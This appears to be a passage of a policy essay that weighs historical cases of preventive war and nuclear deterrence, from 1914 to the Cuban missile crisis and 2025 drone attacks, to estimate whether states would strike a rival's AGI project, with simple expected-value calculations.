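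| Doubt that an attack would work | Atomic bombing alone would not defeat the Soviet Union | Unknown sites; a delay of only four or five years | A few bombs would not be enough |
| Belief that the threat was bearable | Kennan saw Stalin as cautious; Nitze was much more alarmed | Robert Johnson held this view; Kennedy and Bundy did not | Little reliable evidence |
| Moral or political objection | Strong in public, and present in secret papers | Foreign condemnation; a presidential election | Probable American disapproval |

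Almost every reason for rejecting a strike was present in every case, so it is hard to tell what leaders would have done if only one had applied. Similarly, someone who turns down a house that is expensive, damp and far from work might have bought it if the price were the only problem.

The case of China in 1964 gives reasonable support to people who expect restraint. The prospect of a conventional war, political trouble and doubts about effectiveness were enough to stop the United States from attacking a country that had no nuclear weapons. An attacker today would face most of the same difficulties and the risk of nuclear war as well. If the stakes were similar, the case for holding back would be much stronger than it was then. But the stakes may not be similar, because the official analysis in 1964 was that the United States could live with a Chinese bomb.

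The Soviet Union's change of attitude toward China suggests that a target's nuclear weapons do not alone determine whether a state considers attacking it. In 1963 and 1964 China had no usable arsenal, and the Soviets refused even to discuss an attack. By 1969 China could retaliate with nuclear weapons, yet the Soviets were at least threatening to attack. The danger of attacking had grown, but so had the hostility between the two countries. China's nuclear weapons may still have helped to prevent an attack.

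The American debate over the Soviet Union offers better support for nuclear deterrence. In the early 1950s, when the Soviet arsenal was small, interest in preventive war, or at least in a policy that risked general war, was strong among senior officials. By the end of 1954, the arsenal was larger and American policy had become defensive, although the two countries remained bitter enemies. We would expect this if fear of retaliation held leaders back. But other things had changed too. Stalin had died, the Korean War had ended, and Dulles opposed an aggressive strategy.

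These years also come closest to the case the record seems to lack, in which leaders saw their country's survival at stake and an attack could have led to nuclear war. Nitze's team wrote in 1950 that the survival of the United States, and of civilization itself, might depend on the outcome of the struggle with the Soviet Union. They thought time favored the Soviets in some respects and wanted to accept more risk, but they still rejected a preventive attack. This is evidence that high stakes do not automatically outweigh the harm an attack could do. It is more relevant to AGI than the 1964 decision about China because the people involved were much more afraid.

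However, Nitze's team thought the United States could stay safe without attacking by building more and better weapons, and the Truman administration did so. Robert Johnson's argument about China similarly depended on overwhelming American nuclear superiority, which he expected to keep China cautious after it had the bomb. In both cases American leaders could let a rival's program succeed and rely on their own arsenal afterward. Leaders who thought a rival's AGI would make their arsenal useless would not have that option, and none of the three episodes shows what a government does without it.

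## Whether great powers have taken comparable risks over other shifts in power

Governments have feared falling behind a rival for many reasons besides its nuclear program, and that fear has sometimes led to crises or war. These cases are another reference class for AI, and they are much less reassuring than the record of strikes on weapons programs.

### Copeland's argument about declining powers

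The political scientist Dale Copeland argues in *The Origins of Major War* (2000) that major wars usually begin with a great power that is strong but expects to decline. Some earlier theorists had blamed rising states that wanted more status and rewards. Copeland replies that a rising state has no reason to attack while it is still rising, because it could get what it wants more easily by waiting. But a declining state has a reason to attack early, because its prospects worsen as it waits.

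When there are several great powers, a declining state needs a large military lead before a major war becomes likely. When there are only two, it may attack if they are roughly equal, and sometimes even if it is the weaker one. War also becomes more likely when leaders think the decline will be deep and inevitable, so Copeland looks at a state's economy and potential power as well as its armed forces. A state with the best army but much less economic and potential power can expect to lose its lead for good.

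Only two countries lead in AI, so by Copeland's reasoning either might attack if it expected to decline. The United States might do so if China were about to overtake it, and China might if it expected an American lead in AGI to become permanent.

By Copeland's count, declining powers began both world wars and seven major wars before 1900. If rising and declining states were equally likely to start a war, the probability that declining states started all nine would be (1/2)⁹, or about one in 500. That calculation overstates the support for the theory, because a scholar who knows who attacked may find it easier to see signs of decline in the attacker.

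We also cannot infer from nine wars how often decline leads to war, because that depends on how many declines there were. If great powers went through 18 serious declines in the same centuries, half ended in major war, but if they went through 90, only a tenth did. Britain accepted the rise of the United States around 1900, and the Soviet Union declined and then collapsed without attacking anyone to prevent it, even though it had thousands of nuclear weapons.

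### Germany in 1914

Copeland's best case is the First World War. He restates it in *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues 2017), a debate with the historians Marc Trachtenberg and Stephen Schuker. German leaders expected Russia to finish a large military buildup by about 1917. On July 6, 1914, Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg told his secretary, Kurt Riezler, that "the future belongs to Russia." Bethmann Hollweg expected a war to overturn the existing order whether Germany won or lost. Helmuth von Moltke, the army's chief of staff, thought a war would ruin European civilization for decades but still pressed for one.

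All three scholars accept that fear of Russia influenced German policy. They disagree about what German leaders wanted most. Copeland sets out the two views by ranking the possible outcomes:

| | Germany's preferences according to Copeland | Germany's preferences as Copeland reads Trachtenberg |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support | Local war against Serbia |
| Second | Local war against Serbia | Negotiated peace |
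| Third | Negotiated peace | Peace as it was |
| Fourth | Peace as it was | Continental war with Austria-Hungary's support |
| Worst | Continental war without allies | Continental war without allies |

In the right-hand column, Germany risks general war to get something smaller, as in the game of chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each hopes the other will swerve. In the left-hand column, Germany wants general war, so no concession could have satisfied it.

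Copeland's evidence is mostly about timing. In February 1913, with German military preparations unfinished, Bethmann warned Austria-Hungary that using force against Serbia would be a huge error, but in July 1914 he encouraged it. On August 1 Germany declared war on Russia while diplomats were still talking, although its army was not going to fight there for weeks. Copeland concludes that Berlin feared Russia would back down.

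Trachtenberg thinks Germany and others were running a risk. Some French generals also thought it better to fight soon, and President Raymond Poincaré wrote in early August that the worst thing that could happen was for Germany to accept American mediation. Copeland answers that the French preferred peace until they saw that Germany had made war unavoidable. Other historians reject the preventive explanation altogether. Trachtenberg cites Hew Strachan and Thomas Otte, who deny that Bethmann was thinking of preventive war. The New Criterion's *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2015) summarizes Christopher Clark as holding that the generals favored preventive war but the Kaiser opposed it. Some of Copeland's evidence comes from Riezler's diary, and historians have questioned whether Riezler later rewrote the July 1914 entries.

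Schuker agrees with Copeland that Germany was mainly responsible, but thinks its fears had little basis. German leaders had no intelligence that Russia would turn hostile once it had rearmed. Their ambassador in London, Prince Lichnowsky, told them that Russia had no motive to attack. The banker Max Warburg and the shipowner Albert Ballin tried to persuade the Kaiser that Germany was growing stronger every year and could safely wait, and Schuker notes that later economic statistics support their view.

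I am not sure which ranking is right, but the case for worrying about AI does not depend on Copeland's. In either version, a great power at peace knowingly risked a ruinous war because it feared how powerful a rival would become. If Schuker is right, the forecast behind that fear was mistaken, and forecasts about AGI are at least as uncertain as those about Russian railways were.

Germany also had the alternative of spending more on its military. The historian Niall Ferguson, whom Trachtenberg cites, points out that it was spending only about 3.5 percent of its national income on defense and could have afforded more, but its domestic politics and institutions prevented an increase. The Truman administration, facing a similar fear in 1950, chose to rearm. A country that is behind in AI may likewise be less likely to attack if it can still raise the money, chips and electricity to catch up.

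### Germany in 1941

Copeland applies the same theory to the Second World War. Germany had rearmed early, and one estimate he cites makes it almost twice as strong as Britain and France combined in 1939–40. The same estimate makes it a match for the Soviet Union on the eastern front in 1941–42, even while it fought in the west. But the Soviet Union had far more people and land and was industrializing fast. On this view, Germany invaded in June 1941 because its lead would not last.

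The obvious objection is that Hitler wanted the war for other reasons. He had called for German expansion into Russia in *Mein Kampf* in the 1920s, when the Soviet Union was weak, and his government planned to seize land, enslave part of the population and let millions starve. Fear of Soviet growth may have affected when he attacked, but someone with those aims would have wanted to attack a stagnant Soviet Union too. Hitler also hoped that defeating it would leave Britain without a possible ally and make it give up. (A few writers claim that Stalin was about to invade Germany, which would make the attack preemptive. Most historians reject this.)

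The invasion is also weak evidence that leaders will accept terrible losses to stop a rival, because German planners expected to win within months and with fairly light losses. They were disastrously wrong. A government competing over AI may make the same mistake and attack a dangerous opponent because it has persuaded itself that the opponent is not dangerous.

### What statistics and experiments add

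Unlike case studies of famous wars, Bell and Johnson's *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) includes shifts in power that ended peacefully. Researchers usually measure the power that states have at a given time, but the theory of preventive war concerns the power that leaders expect their rivals to have later. Bell and Johnson therefore build a statistical model that forecasts each state's future chance of winning a war. They find that a higher forecast for one state makes its rival more likely to start a war against it.

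This supports the basic idea behind Copeland's and Fearon's theories. It does not show how strong the effect is when both sides can destroy each other's cities, because very few pairs of states have been in that position.

In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) varied the cost of war directly in an experiment where people played a two-stage bargaining game. In each stage, the rising player made an offer, and the declining player accepted it or fought. The rising player's chance of winning a fight increased between the stages. Declining players fought less often when the shift in power was smaller, when the rising player could make binding commitments, and when the players could communicate or met repeatedly. High costs of fighting almost eliminated preventive wars, although this depended on what the rising player offered in the first stage.

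Powell's model predicts this result, which favors the view that nuclear weapons discourage preventive attacks. But the participants were bargaining in a laboratory, and none believed their country would cease to exist if they accepted a bad offer.

### The Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962 American reconnaissance aircraft photographed nuclear missile sites that the Soviet Union was secretly building in Cuba. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* uses the crisis that followed as its precedent for a great power risking nuclear war over a decisive shift in power. But most of Kennedy's advisers did not think the missiles would shift power decisively.

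On October 16, Bundy asked how much the missiles changed the strategic balance. McNamara said the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it "substantially," but he thought "not at all." Far more American weapons could reach the Soviet Union than Soviet weapons could reach the United States, and the Soviets could already destroy some American cities with missiles based on their own territory. The next day Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen wrote that the advisers generally agreed the missiles did not significantly alter the balance of power.

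Kennedy's worry was more political. He had warned publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba. He thought that if he now did nothing, Khrushchev would take greater risks elsewhere, most likely in Berlin. The sociologist Andreas Glaeser concludes in *Driving Toward Nuclear War* (2025) that the two countries came to the brink of nuclear war over relatively minor strategic and political gains.

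According to *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of recent scholarship, the 1962 crisis was so dangerous partly because Americans had feared since the Soviet Sputnik satellites of 1957 that their country was falling behind in technology. Kennedy had campaigned in 1960 on a "missile gap" that turned out to favor the United States.

At first most of the advisers, and Kennedy himself, leaned toward bombing the missile sites. They moved to a naval blockade, which they called a quarantine, largely because nobody could promise that bombing would work. On October 21, General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Kennedy that the best the air force could offer was to destroy 90 percent of the known missiles. McNamara's notes of the meeting put the known missiles at no more than 60 percent of those on the island. An air strike might therefore have left almost half of them intact:

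1 − 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.46

Any missiles in Cuba that survived an air strike might have been fired at American cities. Bombing would also have killed Soviet soldiers, and Khrushchev might have replied by seizing West Berlin or attacking the American missiles in Turkey. Robert Kennedy, the attorney general, compared a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor. A blockade could not remove the missiles that had already arrived, but it gave Khrushchev time to withdraw them and left an air strike available. He withdrew them in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret promise to remove the missiles from Turkey.

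*At the Brink of Nuclear War* (2021) uses Kennedy's tape recordings to trace the reasoning of key advisers during the Cuban missile crisis, and finds that whether the Soviets could retaliate with nuclear weapons was a crucial predictor of the policies the advisers chose. The crisis therefore provides some of the evidence that was missing from the decisions about Soviet and Chinese nuclear programs. Kennedy had overwhelming nuclear superiority and advisers who wanted to attack, but he held back from bombing partly because a few missiles might survive. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, think the crisis convinced Kennedy that nuclear superiority was worth little.

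However, Kennedy did accept some risk of nuclear war. Sorensen recalled that Kennedy put the odds of the Soviets going to war at "between one out of three and even." Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the simple rule for when to strike. If nuclear war is a loss of 100 and its probability is one in three, the blockade is justified only if leaving the missiles in place is a loss of more than 33. Someone who thought the missiles barely changed the balance of power could not have rated them a third as bad as nuclear war.

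Kennedy may have been exaggerating, or thinking of a war that might stay conventional. He could also take the risk in stages, starting with a blockade, watching what the Soviets did, and making concessions if the danger grew. An air strike would have been much harder to reverse. Leaders may accept a confrontation they think they can control even when they would refuse a single gamble with the same total risk.

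Kennedy and Khrushchev had less control than they thought. On October 27, Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 over Cuba without permission from Moscow, and another U-2 strayed into Soviet airspace. American officials did not know that Soviet troops in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. The political scientist Peter Katzenstein, in *The Missiles of 1962* (2025), treats organizational failures in the two militaries as a possible cause of a nuclear war that neither leader wanted. Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. Nuclear-armed great powers have never gone to war with each other, so that evidence comes from other wars. Copeland and Trachtenberg agree, for example, that military timetables did not force Europe's leaders into war in 1914.

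In the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy risked nuclear war over missiles that McNamara thought made no military difference. But he chose a slower course over bombing, and he traded away American missiles to end the danger. The crisis is therefore evidence against both of the simplest forecasts about AI: that great powers will never risk nuclear war over a change they could live with, and that they will attack even when they have a slower option.

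### Conventional attacks on nuclear-armed states

States without nuclear weapons, or with far fewer of them, have attacked nuclear-armed states several times. On October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in the Sinai and on the Golan Heights, although both governments had reason to believe Israel had the bomb. Their aims were limited. Egypt's president, Anwar Sadat, wanted to take a strip of land across the Suez Canal and force Israel to negotiate, and Syria wanted to recover the Golan. By some Israeli accounts, Defense Minister Moshe Dayan proposed preparing nuclear weapons during the desperate first days, and Prime Minister Golda Meir refused.

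Historians disagree about whether the Israeli bomb kept Arab aims modest. Egypt's army also had a conventional reason not to advance far, because it would have lost the protection of its antiaircraft missiles. In any case, Egypt and Syria were trying to recover land they had lost in 1967, not to stop an Israeli nuclear program.

Ukraine's drone attack of June 2025 is more striking because it hit the nuclear forces of a great power. *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), an essay by former NATO deputy secretary-general Rose Gottemoeller first published by Foreign Affairs, begins with the attack. Ukrainian agents hid drones in cargo trucks near air bases across Russia and launched them over the Russian mobile phone network. By Ukraine's count, they destroyed at least ten bombers and damaged 41 aircraft in all. Russia had stated in 2024 that an attack on its strategic forces could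 bring a nuclear response, but it replied with about 400 drones and 40 missiles, all conventional.

Gottemoeller sees the attack as part of a trend. She also cites the missiles that Iran and its allies have fired at Israel, including at Dimona, and the fighting of May 2025, when India and Pakistan struck deep inside each other's territory. She thinks the attackers are testing the threats of nuclear powers, which have proved unwilling to use their weapons. She expects deterrence by denial (making an attack look futile) to become more valuable than the threat of nuclear retaliation.

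But her title somewhat overstates her argument, because she makes an exception for the relationship that matters most here, the one between Russia and NATO. Russia has avoided attacking NATO territory throughout the war in Ukraine, even though NATO members arm its enemy, and NATO has increased its help in careful steps. Gottemoeller thinks deterrence still works between them, possibly because each has thousands of nuclear weapons and neither could disarm the other in a first strike. She suggests that deterrence still keeps the peace in East Asia too, though she worries that China's growing arsenal may upset this.

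The attacks she describes are better evidence about what nuclear weapons fail to deter. A government that used one would suffer enormously, and it could answer a raid in other ways, so its threat to use one is hard to believe unless its survival is at stake. Russia lost some bombers but kept its land-based missiles and submarines. An attack on a data center that killed few people might therefore carry less than a 6 percent chance of a nuclear response, the level that was enough to deter the attacker in the earlier example.

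The record is too small to show that a nuclear-armed state would hold back from using nuclear weapons if attacked. Suppose we count five cases without a nuclear response: Egypt and Syria in 1973, Iraq's Scud attack on Israel in 1991, Ukraine in 2025, India and Pakistan in 2025, and Iran in 2026. The 95 percent upper bound on the chance of a nuclear response is still 45 percent, and it would take 49 such cases to bring it below 6 percent. Gottemoeller writes that Vladimir Putin evidently came close to using tactical nuclear weapons early in the war, when his troops in southern Ukraine were being routed.

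Ukraine nevertheless comes closest to a case in which a government thought its survival was at stake and attacked a great power despite a nuclear threat. People who distrust the record of restraint can fairly cite it. But Ukraine was already fighting for its survival against the country it attacked, and the raid was not preventive. An American or Chinese government that bombed a rival's AI project would be attacking a country with which it was at peace.

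### Which cases resemble AI

The forecast depends heavily on the reference class. Laplace's rule gave a 20 percent chance of a strike based on the three occasions when a government considered attacking a great power's nuclear program but did not. The political scientist Graham Allison lists sixteen cases since the late fifteenth century in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one, twelve of which ended in war. All twelve were among the fourteen cases before 1945, for which the same rule gives an 81 percent chance of war. For the two cases since 1945, neither of which led to war, it gives 25 percent.

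The three estimates measure different things. Allison counts wars of any origin during rivalries that often lasted for decades, and other scholars dispute which rivalries belong on his list. But the fall from 81 to 25 percent within a single list suggests that the date matters more than whether one studies strikes or wars. Nuclear weapons are the most natural explanation, though two cases cannot rule out other explanations.

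The individual cases resemble a decision about AGI in different ways:

| Case | Did the attacker fear a lasting loss of power? | Could its opponent retaliate with nuclear weapons? | Was the attacker at peace? | What it did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1914 | Yes, in Copeland's view | No | Yes | Went to war |
| Germany, 1941 | Partly, but it also wanted conquest | No | No | Invaded |
| United States, 1962 | Somewhat; mainly a loss of credibility | Yes | Yes | Blockaded Cuba and did not bomb |
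| Egypt and Syria, 1973 | No; they wanted land back | Yes | No settled peace | Attacked with limited aims |
| Ukraine, 2025 | It was already fighting for survival | Yes | No | Attacked nuclear-capable bombers |
| United States or China, over AGI | Possibly | Yes | Presumably | Unknown |

The Cuban missile crisis seems to me the best starting point. It involved two nuclear-armed great powers at peace, and American leaders had to choose between a limited attack and something less. Its main weakness as a guide is that the missiles mattered much less than AGI might. We know that the United States and China can retaliate with nuclear weapons, while the belief that AGI would bring lasting dominance is still a forecast. It therefore makes sense to start with cases in which both sides could retaliate this way, and then ask how far higher stakes would change the result.

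Germany in 1914 becomes a better guide if leaders come to expect a large, irreversible loss of power within a few years. It would become better still if they thought a rival's AGI could disable their nuclear forces. They might then prefer, as Moltke did, a war they could still survive to a later one they could not.

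## Whether leaders would value AGI above a rival's nuclear arsenal

American leaders could accept a Soviet or Chinese bomb because their own nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. People who expect a strike on an AI project fear that AGI would remove this protection. Nuclear deterrence would probably survive AGI, but under the simple rule for when to strike, a chance of about one in six that it would fail can be enough to make a strike look worthwhile.

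### Why losing to AGI might be worse than facing another arsenal

A new nuclear arsenal makes its owner harder to attack but does not disarm other states. AGI would be a greater threat if it led to weapons that could disarm a nuclear power.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that introduced MAIM, distinguishes two degrees of advantage. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals with new drones, or with a cyberweapon that suddenly wrecked their infrastructure, but the rivals' nuclear weapons would still deter it from threatening their survival. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could neutralize those nuclear weapons too. It might be able to find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever its rival fired back. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare a country that alone had superintelligence to the conquistadors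 facing the Aztecs. They think that even the pursuit of such power could tempt a rival to attack a data center while it still could.

Katzke and Futerman (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *The Manhattan Trap*. People who want the United States to race to superintelligence often say it would give a decisive military advantage, even over countries with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman reply that if this is true, China and Russia have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. They add that superintelligence would give such an advantage only if it undermined nuclear retaliation and increased military power so suddenly that rivals could neither catch up nor intervene in time.

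Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that full-scale American nuclear retaliation would be about as bad for the attacker as letting the United States have superintelligence. But the attacker might hope that a limited attack would not escalate, and might prefer the risk of escalation to permanent insecurity. They think the leading country could avoid the danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, if its rivals thought they could win the race themselves, or if it could hide its project. A project that needs huge data centers is hard to hide. They also cite a war game about a race to very powerful AI, in which trailing countries regularly ended up fighting.

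This argument is conditional. Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who favor a race to show where those assumptions lead, without defending them. If superintelligence would not give a decisive advantage, leaders have much less reason to race for it or to attack anyone who does.

The same dispute affects a formal comparison in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). In a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if the prize for winning is greater than

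(k + (1 − s)D) / s

Here s is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, k is the cost of launching it, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. If k is 1 and D is 100, the prize has to be worth more than 44 to justify a strike when s is 70 percent, and more than 910 when s is 10 percent. A secure second strike therefore makes attacking pointless. The paper argues that nothing similar restrains a country in a race to AGI, because the winner would dominate the loser completely and the loser could not strike back. But people disagree about whether the loser could strike back. If it kept a working nuclear arsenal, the winner would still risk retaliation.

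A rival's project could also do unintended harm. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that if one country loses control of a very capable AI, all countries are in danger. This danger matters even to a government that trusts its rival, but it also gives both governments a reason to slow down together. Katzke and Futerman think that each would prefer to hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

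In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung are more doubtful that states would strike, but think it more likely if a rival's AI were evidently going through an intelligence explosion. It is unclear what would make this evident to a foreign government. They write that an early stage of the process is arguably already under way, because AI coding agents do so much of the work of building new AI. They also point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way analysts count missiles. A worried government might therefore mistake fast progress for an intelligence explosion, or miss a real one until it was too late to intervene.

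### Why Fearon expects nuclear deterrence to survive

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon begins by explaining that nuclear weapons let a country destroy its enemy's cities even while losing on the battlefield, whereas before it had to defeat the enemy's army first. This is why North Korea is fairly safe from invasion, although it has less than half the population of South Korea and 2 percent of China's. The United States has a vastly larger economy than North Korea, but it has not been able to overthrow the Kim government or even make it stop building nuclear weapons.

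The same reasoning applies to the wealth that AGI might create. If AGI made the American economy ten times the size of China's, the United States could buy far more tanks and drones, but it still could not safely invade a country able to destroy American cities. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country that cares more about the outcome can outbid a stronger one.

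AGI could change this only if it made possible either a disarming first strike or a nearly perfect defense. To disarm a major nuclear power, an attacker would have to find and destroy its submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stocks of weapons almost simultaneously. Thousands of steps would have to go right on the first attempt.

A simple calculation shows how demanding this is. Suppose the target has 300 launchers and the attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is

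0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

On average, three launchers would survive, each able to destroy one or more cities. For a 90 percent chance of destroying every launcher, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.96 percent against each one.

The calculation assumes that the launchers fail or survive independently. A cyberattack that cut communications might disable all of them at once, which would greatly help the attacker. Fearon answers that such damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the defender recovered. The defender could also protect its orders in advance with printed tables of random codes.

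Even a superintelligence cannot calculate from information it does not have, so it could not predict which plan a commander will choose by flipping a coin in private. A defender could use the same method to move its launchers. Fearon also passes on a suggestion that countries that fear AI will make submarines easy to find in the oceans could keep their missile submarines in large lakes, such as Lake Superior or Lake Baikal, where enemy ships and submarines can't reach them.

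He thinks a perfect defense is even less likely. An attacker can overwhelm missile defenses with decoys and missiles that change course unpredictably. Even if those defenses became excellent, the attacker could deliver bombs in other ways, for example with underwater drones released near a port. Countries that fail to keep out large shipments of drugs might also fail to keep out a small nuclear device.

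Fearon isn't sure what anyone could do if AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who control a country's nuclear weapons. But he thinks that anyone who assumes AGI could do anything physics permits can no longer reason about policy, because the only sensible course would then be to destroy all work on AGI everywhere at once.

The argument is most convincing for a country that has time to respond. Moving submarines, building decoys and redesigning communications could take years, but people who expect an intelligence explosion think AI could improve enormously in months. Fearon accepts that AGI could improve a country's chances of a successful first strike if its rival's forces did not change. He thinks this probably would not lead to a planned attack, because leaders seldom see enough to gain from one. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to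 strike.

The countermeasures could be dangerous too. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, expect that a frightened government might let more people order a nuclear launch, so that killing the president would not disarm the country. It might also build a system that launches automatically unless someone regularly stops it. Such measures would preserve deterrence but would increase the risk of accidental war.

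In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung object that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They suggest that people trying to work out whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. This is a fair warning against certainty, but our ignorance does not make a disarming strike likely. Fearon identifies specific obstacles, and people who expect AGI to overcome them have mostly listed weapons that might do so without showing how anyone would build them. AGI therefore seems unlikely to end nuclear deterrence, though it seems unreasonable to rule that out.

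If Fearon is right, a country that fears a rival's AGI can strengthen its own forces instead of attacking, as the United States did after 1950. It could buy submarines, decoys and secure communications. This would be expensive, but much less dangerous than bombing a nuclear-armed rival.

### What a country could lose even if deterrence held

Nuclear weapons protect a country's survival much better than they protect its influence. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the United States had too little at stake to make a nuclear threat believable. They think that if China built AGI first and gained far stronger conventional forces, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose its power to police the world. For example, it probably couldn't convince anyone that it would start a nuclear war over the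 South China Sea.

China's government could face a similar loss over Taiwan. If an American lead in AI made it impossible for China to take Taiwan by force, or to prevent it from declaring independence, Chinese leaders might consider that a national disaster, even though nobody could safely invade China itself. How much they would risk to prevent that loss depends on how much they care about Taiwan, which outsiders can only guess.

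AGI might help less on the battlefield than these examples suggest. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that intelligence can't remove the gamble from war. Germany famously outwitted France in 1940, but French and British generals might have cut off and surrounded the advancing army if they had understood the plan sooner. Even if AGI found the best gamble available, the general who took it could still lose. Competent opponents also avoid being predictable, and they would look for blind spots in a military AI, which might make strange mistakes when it was new.

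Weisiger thinks speed would help more, for example by letting a military coordinate swarms of drones that overwhelm local defenses. But opponents adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done by countering drones with jamming and simple netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment so quickly that a country with AGI would still depend on how fast its factories could replace its losses. Even a complete victory might not bring the political result the winner's leaders wanted, as the United States found in Iraq and Afghanistan.

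Weisiger concludes that the first country with AGI would gain less than many people expect, and that preventive war over it should be unlikely if policymakers agree. His examples are more persuasive about AI that fights better with familiar weapons than about superintelligence that quickly invents new ones and runs the factories that make them. Still, they are a good reason to think that a country with a working deterrent would lose much less from falling behind in AI than from nuclear war.

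### How high the stakes would have to be

Under the simple rule, a state strikes when pL > C + qN, where L stands for the stakes. With the values from the earlier example (a 70 percent chance of success, a 10 percent chance of retaliation, a direct cost of 1 and a loss from nuclear war of 100), the state should strike if

L > (1 + 0.1 × 100) / 0.7 ≈ 15.7

A rival's success would thus have to be about 16 percent as bad as nuclear war. Many leaders might consider losing the AI race less bad than that if it meant losing influence abroad, but most would probably consider it worse if it meant losing independence. If the strike had only a 35 percent chance of success, L would have to be above 31.

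How large L could get depends on what leaders think is the worst that could happen to their country. Katzke and Futerman assume that a state whose main goal is survival regards being at an enemy's mercy as a worst-case outcome, equal to human extinction. If defeat by AGI is at worst as bad as nuclear war, then L cannot be greater than N. At that ceiling, where both equal 100, the rule becomes

p > q + 0.01

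Even the highest stakes therefore justify a strike only if it is more likely to work than to cause nuclear war. This rules out a desperate attack with a 20 percent chance of success and a 30 percent chance of nuclear war. But it does little to restrain an attacker who expects the strike to work. If a strike had a 70 percent chance of success, a leader who was sure of total defeat would accept up to a 69 percent chance of nuclear war.

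However, no leader could be sure of total defeat. Let r be the chance that the rival's project would lead to a defeat as bad as nuclear war. If we ignore milder defeats, L is 100r, so it exceeds the threshold of 15.7 when r is greater than 15.7 percent. This is the most worrying result of the calculation, because a leader could think Fearon was probably right about nuclear deterrence and still conclude that a strike was worth the risk.

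There is also a problem with the ceiling. The rule adds the two losses together, so a country that suffers nuclear war and then defeat by AGI loses 200. If a country can be destroyed only once, the most it can lose is 100, apart from the small direct cost. Suppose the strike's success and the rival's retaliation are independent. A state that strikes then loses 1 for certain, loses 100 if nuclear war follows, and faces its rival's AGI only if there is no nuclear war and the strike has failed. It should strike if

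r > (q + 0.01) / (1 − (1 − q)(1 − p))

The table compares the two versions for a strike with a 70 percent chance of success.

| Chance of nuclear retaliation | Chance of total defeat that would justify a strike, if the losses add up | The same, if a country can be destroyed only once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 3% |
| 5% | 9% | 8% |
| 10% | 16% | 15% |
| 30% | 44% | 39% |
| 50% | 73% | 60% |
| 70% | No chance is high enough | 78% |
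| 90% | No chance is high enough | 94% |

The two versions hardly differ when retaliation is unlikely, but they differ greatly for a desperate leader. A leader who is certain that the country is lost, and that nothing could be worse, has reason to try almost anything. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller gives Japan in 1941 as an example of strategic desperation leading to a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders who expected a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate. The ceiling therefore applies to reasonable leaders in moderately bad situations and should not reassure us about desperate ones.

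Many people would consider defeat by a rival with AGI much less bad than nuclear war, because most of a conquered population would probably survive and might regain its freedom. During the Second World War, when scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere, the physicist Arthur Compton thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk ending the human race. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. A ruler's priorities may also differ from the population's. An authoritarian leader who expects to lose power, and perhaps be killed, may see little difference between foreign domination and nuclear war.

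Nobody can measure these numbers, so they are mainly useful for showing which disagreements matter. A government that puts the chance of total defeat at 5 percent and the chance of nuclear retaliation at 10 percent is far from having reason to strike. A government that puts both at 20 percent is much closer to striking, because it would do so if it raised its estimate of total defeat to 30 percent.

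### What leaders said and did in 2025 and 2026

American leaders have often talked as if the stakes were enormous. The White House called its 2025 plan for AI *Winning the Race*, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But his administration has repeatedly loosened controls on exports of advanced chips, for example by allowing Nvidia to ship H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that thought AI would decide its survival would be very unlikely to let companies sell its rival the hardware, so either American leaders don't believe the slogan in its strongest sense, or they care more about other things, such as sales and trade relations.

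Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also find little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that people connected to the United States created almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. China's leaders may think differently in private, and might join a race if they came to believe the Americans were running one.

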